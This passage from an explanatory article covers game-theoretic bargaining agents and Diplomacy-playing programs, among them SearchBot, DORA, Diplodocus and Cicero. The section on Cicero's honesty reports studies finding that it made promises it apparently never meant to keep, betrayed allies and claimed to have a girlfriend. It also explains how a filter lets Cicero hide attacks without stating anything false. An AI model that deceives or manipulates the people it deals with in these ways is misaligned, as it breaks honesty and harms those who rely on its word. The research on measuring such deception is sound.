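| Competitive agent 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 |
| Competitive agent 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the fairest agent did about as well for the pair as two people do. The agent and its human partner averaged 6.69 each, which is within the margin of error of the 6.93 averaged by two people. People also earned more with this agent than with each other. A company that wants an agent to bargain for it might prefer the self-play agent, which earned the most for itself, although its lead over the fairest agent is also within the margin of error.

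The two competitive agents had done best against other programs but earned the least when negotiating with people. This may be partly because people failed to reach agreement more often with the agents (21 of 547 games) than with each other (one of 483).

These results can't be compared directly with Hagan's, because Hagan's game is much smaller and the EFR strategies never faced people. But they suggest that a bargaining program needs to predict accurately how its partner will behave, and that distance from a correlated equilibrium doesn't measure this ability.

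### When nobody knows the payoffs

In Deal or No Deal, the program is given its own side's exact values and the exact probability of each set of values the other side could have. A company preparing for a negotiation has to guess both.

A wrong guess about what the other player wants can change which offer seems best. Suppose the first player values the book at 3 and the hat at 2, and can make only one offer. The other player wants either only the hat, with probability *q*, or only the book, and refuses anything worthless to them. Offering the hat and keeping the book earns the first player 3*q* on average, while offering the book and keeping the hat earns 2(1 − *q*), so offering the hat is better only if *q* is above 40%. If CFR is run with *q* set to 50% when it is really 20%, the resulting strategy offers the hat and earns 0.6 on average instead of 1.6. More iterations can't fix this,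 because they use the same wrong probability.

### From poker to business deals

In February 2017, Tuomas Sandholm, one of the makers of the poker program Libratus, told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that its algorithms work for any game with hidden information, and listed negotiations between businesses first among the possible uses. Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, quotes Brown and Sandholm as saying that the techniques "are not specific to poker", and reports that Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded, had an exclusive licence to the technology.

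Libratus's guarantee covers only zero-sum games, and a business negotiation usually isn't zero-sum. Sandholm also limited the claim to situations that can be "modeled theoretically as a game", which assumes that someone has already worked out the possible offers and what they are worth to each side.

Similar predictions followed Ataraxos, the Stratego program. Zewe wrote in September 2026 that it could be adapted to help people with business negotiations. Gabriele Farina, one of its creators, stressed that real problems often have too many possibilities to list. Ataraxos handles that difficulty well, but it doesn't help two sides settle on the same split or find out what a deal is worth to the other side.

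The only large contract on public record is for military work. Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*, quoting WIRED, reports that Strategy Robot, another company Sandholm founded, received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million in August 2018. According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, the contract was to study how to apply Sandholm's algorithms to military simulations. There appears to be no public record of a company using either Libratus's methods or Ataraxos to negotiate a real deal.

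Li and colleagues are more cautious about their own agents, warning that the method can produce exploitative strategies that are hard to explain and don't match what the user intended. They want thorough testing, ideally by an outside party, and a controlled study with people before anyone deploys such an agent.

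## Can it negotiate with people, as in Diplomacy?

Programs that use regret minimisation can play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, as well as strong human players. The successful ones also learned from records of human games. A program trained only against itself beat top players at a two-player version, but did no better than an average person in the full game. Conversation is also difficult, because CFR needs a list of possible moves and people can say anything.

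### Seven players and no binding promises

Each of Diplomacy's seven players commands a European power on a map of 75 provinces. Of these, 34 contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. If nobody wins, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of all the players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the average across the seven players is 14.3%.

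On each turn, players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water or support another unit. A unit needs support to dislodge another of equal strength, and that support may come from another player's unit. The support has to match the move exactly, so allies need to agree on details in private conversations before each turn. As Meta AI explains, no agreement is binding, so players can misrepresent their plans.

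The total score is fixed, but two players can gain together at the others' expense, so CFR isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Most research began with "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk. The whole board is public, and the only hidden information is the orders the other players are writing. Each turn resembles a huge game of Rock-Paper-Scissors, which regret matching can handle by itself if the program can estimate how good the next position will be. But a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the program also needs a way to find the few worth considering.

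### Adding regret matching to human habits

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, took both the candidate orders and the estimates from human play. They trained a neural network to imitate players in 46,148 online games. Their program, SearchBot, uses it on every turn:

1. For each player, SearchBot lists the sets of orders that the network considers most likely, usually five for each unit the player has.
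2. It runs regret matching with all seven players choosing from their lists at the same time.
3. To value a combination of orders, it lets the network play everyone's next two or three turns and then estimate the final scores.
4. It draws its own orders from the strategy in the last iteration.

If each of the seven players has 20 candidate actions, there are 1.28 billion combinations. SearchBot avoids evaluating them all by sampling one action for each player in every iteration. It then compares each player's alternatives against the other players' sampled actions, which takes only 140 evaluations per iteration.

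Looking ahead in this way helps a great deal. Against six copies of DipNet, an older imitation program, the network alone scored 20.2% and SearchBot scored 51.1%. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot scored 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

The top two players from the 2017 world championship also looked for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of the same program. They averaged 22.5% against the network alone but only 5.7% against SearchBot. A trained opponent scored at least 42% against a fast imitation of SearchBot. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot itself is harder to exploit, but it was too slow for them to train an opponent against it.

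They also tested whether separate runs of regret matching would settle on incompatible equilibria for the same turn. When they averaged strategies from independent runs, the result was about as close to equilibrium as each run on its own. One likely reason is that every run started from the same human candidate moves and assumed the same human play afterwards.

### DORA: learning without people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained their program, DORA, without human data. It starts with untrained networks and plays against itself. One network proposes orders and another estimates the value of positions. Each turn, DORA runs regret matching on the proposed orders, and it trains both networks on the results.

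DORA looks for good orders that the first network misses. It takes promising orders and changes those of a few neighbouring units. Completely random orders rarely help. In one position, Austria had exactly two ways to dislodge a French unit, and choosing at random would find one about once in a million tries.

DORA first played a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum and so has no selection problem. It beat top human players in all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. An opponent trained specifically to beat it still won 90.5% of the time, so DORA was far from an equilibrium.

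In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another:

| Single program | Other six players | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Similar program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

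SearchBot scored almost nothing against six copies of DORA, so DORA isn't simply weaker than SearchBot. A lone outsider doesn't always fail, since the program in the last row scored well above average.

DORA's two training runs are the clearest evidence that self-play produces conventions that others don't share. The runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet the agent from each did badly among copies of the other. For example, when two players attack a third, either can move while the other supports, but both have to expect the same arrangement, as in the demand game. Copies from one training run learn to expect the same arrangement, but people and other programs may expect a different one.

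DORA's 22.8% against DipNet suggests that good tactics can make up for unfamiliar conventions if the opponents are weak enough. More self-play wouldn't necessarily help against stronger opponents, because the rules don't favour the conventions that people happen to use.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a remedy called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. If π is the player's strategy and τ is the predicted human strategy, the player maximises

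*u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ),

where *u* is the expected score. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two strategies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The program looks for an equilibrium of this modified game with a version of hedge, another rule for keeping regret low. In each iteration, it chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

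exp[(*Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)) / (κ + λ)].

*Q*(*a*) is the average score the action would have given so far, and κ is a number that shrinks over the iterations. Once κ is negligible, the probability is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), so the program starts from the human probability and raises it for actions with higher average scores.

Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10%, although the second earns 0.1 more on average. The program chooses the second order 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and almost 100% with λ = 0.01. It never chooses an order that people never choose, however much that order earns.

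DeepNash, the Stratego program, changed its reference strategy during training to remove the bias that a similar penalty introduced. In Diplomacy the penalty is meant to bias the program towards human play, so the human reference strategy stays fixed.

### Diplodocus

The right value of λ depends on the player, since some people follow habits more closely than others. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore draw λ at random for each simulated player in every iteration, from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, their program, Diplodocus, chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. It models other players as keeping fairly close to human habits, but departs from those habits itself when that improves its expected result. Diplodocus also trains through self-play with the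 penalty in place, so it evaluates positions on the assumption that play will continue in a human-like way.

One tournament had 200 no-press games, each with one program and six people. Four programs played 50 games each, and the ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
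| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus used different values of λ in training. BRBot learned the best reply to predicted human play, without assuming that the other players would also look for better moves.

Luck could explain Diplodocus's lead over BRBot but is unlikely to explain its lead over DORA. Human data therefore accounts for most of Diplodocus's advantage in this tournament. The benefit of computing an equilibrium is clearer in matches among programs, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot 18%, with standard errors of about one point. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

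### Cicero: turning plans into messages

Meta's program Cicero added conversation in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes its two main parts: a planner that uses piKL and a language model that writes messages. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 40,408 human games with nearly 13 million messages.

Before each message, Cicero does the following:

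1. It predicts how people would act, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. It uses piKL to adjust those predictions for what would benefit each player.
3. It picks the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions, with a small penalty for orders that don't fit its conversations.
4. It also picks orders it would like its partner to give. These must be ones the partner is reasonably likely to choose, and among them it takes the best for itself.
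5. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders. Filters then reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

If the plan is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the language model might generate a message asking Italy for that support. Experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model's input included the board but not the plan.

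Cicero can change its plan in response to another player's reply. In one position, it was playing France and offered to stop fighting England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet. If England answered with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack and stayed to defend. If England asked for concessions that would have left Cicero exposed, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies on the coast. The planner can reject a promise if keeping it would be against the other player's interests, though it never labels a message as a lie.

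Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league with five-minute turns. It scored 25.8%, compared with an average of 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its planner does not run CFR over a game tree. Like SearchBot and Diplodocus, it treats each turn as a separate game, and its last step is to choose the best reply to how it predicts the other players will act, rather than to play its part of an equilibrium.

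### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say the planner kept Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, the designers wanted this because honesty is more common and more useful among strong players, whose long-term plans depend on allies. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* reports that team member Mike Lewis implied on social media that Cicero could not deliberately deceive.

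In *AI Deception* (2023), Peter Park and colleagues strongly disagree. They examined Cicero's games and found promises they believe it never intended to keep, and attacks on allies once an alliance stopped being useful. In another message, Cicero mentioned having a girlfriend.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as honesty. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* calls Cicero honest in the sense that its messages are meant to convey its actual plan. But Cicero recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message and isn't bound by earlier promises, so a message that was accurate when sent can be false by the end of the turn.

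Cicero's design also allows it to make promises that are false from the start. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model works from a prediction of what a person would do, so a promise about next year doesn't come from Cicero's plan. One of the filters rejects messages that would reveal too much to an enemy, which lets Cicero conceal an attack without stating anything false.

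In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured this across 24 new games. They recorded what people planned before each conversation and asked them to mark lies. A parser then compared the messages with the final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a promise | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
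| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |

People suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from each other, although the parser found that Cicero broke fewer promises than they did. They may have been suspicious because they knew a program was playing and usually worked out which players it controlled. But only about half the broken promises the parser reported were real, and it can't detect a betrayed alliance unless someone promised a particular order. Its results therefore don't refute the examples that Park and colleagues found.

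Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It controlled 99 of the 168 seats, so if all the players were equally good, it would have won about 14. Most of its strength seems to come from tactics. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player 0.2 supply centres on average, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Talking may matter more with people, because Cicero predicts their plans less well than its copies' plans.

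### Choosing a tone as a move

Gemp, Patel and colleagues apply CFR to conversation more directly in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024). The moves in their game are instructions to a language model, such as "use an assertive tone". The solver picks an instruction, and the language model writes the message. They treat the exact wording as a chance event, like the deal in poker. The conversation ends after a fixed number of messages or when another language model judges it finished. A language model also works out the payoffs.

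They tried three kinds of conversation. In one, two people with private calendars arrange a meeting, and the moves are days to propose. In another, traders exchange fruit and choose a calm, assertive or submissive tone, or leave the tone unspecified. In the third, debaters choose whether to appeal to logic, character or emotion. In all three, the moves are listed before the statements are written, whereas the Werewolf researchers had a language model write statements and then grouped them.

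The table averages 200 games of each kind. The first column of figures shows what a player gains by switching to CFR's instructions when both players would otherwise leave the style unspecified. The second shows what players could still gain by deviating once both follow CFR.

| Conversation | Gain from using CFR | Remaining gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Arranging a meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
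| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

CFR helped in all three, and the strategies were close to equilibrium within the listed moves. The second column doesn't cover anything outside the list, such as a threat or a joke. The players were language models, so the results don't show how well the instructions would work on people.

A second solver extends the list using a double oracle method. It tries new instructions at random and keeps the best reply to the current equilibrium. In the fruit game, it added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". DORA uses the same idea to find new orders.

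A language model must write a message for every branch, so the number of messages grows quickly with the length of the conversation. With four instructions and one sampled message for each, four turns take 340 messages and ten turns take about 1.4 million. To avoid solving every new conversation, Gemp and colleagues trained a small network to imitate CFR's choices. When players could choose between this network and the ordinary language model, at equilibrium they used the network 76% of the time for fruit trading but only 44% for meetings. Gemp and colleagues suspect that the network's summary of the conversation captured its tone but contained little about which day to propose.

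### Language models that play directly

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose models using only prompts. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and each turn included three rounds of negotiation. The researchers reported error rates of 6% to 14%, which they considered high but unsurprising for models without special training.

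Conversation seemed to reduce the advantage of OpenAI's o3 over Kimi-K2, another general-purpose model. o3's lead was 3.1 points on the benchmark's own scale without conversation and 0.65 with it, the latter well within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that o3 plays more strongly when it has no negotiated obligations, but the change could be due to chance because there were so few games. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since then.

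*DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for the version of Diplomacy without talking. The model chooses its orders directly, without searching for an equilibrium each turn. It played against versions of Cicero with and without equilibrium search.

Cicero's results show that winning is a poor measure of how well a model negotiates. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) instead classifies what players write, for example by whether a message discusses plans for a move, and compares language models with people. It also reviews earlier work on free-text negotiation. In one of those studies, a test on 35 tasks, GPT-4 was strong overall but struggled with subjective judgement and with adapting its strategy. These studies measure the conversation and don't use an equilibrium to choose what to say.

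### What the planner leaves out

A negotiator can always propose something new. Cicero's plans contain only orders for itself and its partner, so the planner can't choose to ask a question, explain a past move or trade a piece of information. The language model may still produce such messages, but only by imitating people. Gemp and colleagues find new styles of speaking by adding instructions one at a time, but someone would also have to work out the payoff of a new kind of deal.

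Unknown preferences are a problem here, as they are with listed offers. Diplomacy's rules define winning, and records of human games show roughly how people pursue it. But a penalty for departing from human play can't help if the model of human play is based on people with different preferences.

Cicero's planner ignores reputation even within a single game of Diplomacy. It values future positions from the board alone, so a loyal ally and a betrayed one count the same if their units are in the same places. Suppose that attacking an ally gains one supply centre now, but the ally's help would be worth 0.3 centres a turn. With five turns left, loyalty is worth 1.5 centres and is the better choice, but the planner can't make this comparison properly. People seem to have taken advantage of this. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, human players admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages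 to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that the players didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge.

CFR could in principle account for grudges by searching many turns ahead and treating each history of promises and betrayals separately. But Gray and colleagues point out that the game tree grows exponentially with the number of turns, even without conversation. Another approach is to change the rules to make agreements binding. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, programs negotiate joint plans as contracts, so they don't have to trust each other to carry them out. The researchers also study what makes programs keep their word when they could mislead each other.

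Reputation matters less in anonymous matches than it would in business. Cicero's opponents in the 2022 league couldn't see its username, so they couldn't punish it in one game for what it had done in another. A company's negotiating program would deal with the same suppliers repeatedly, and they would remember whether it had kept its promises.
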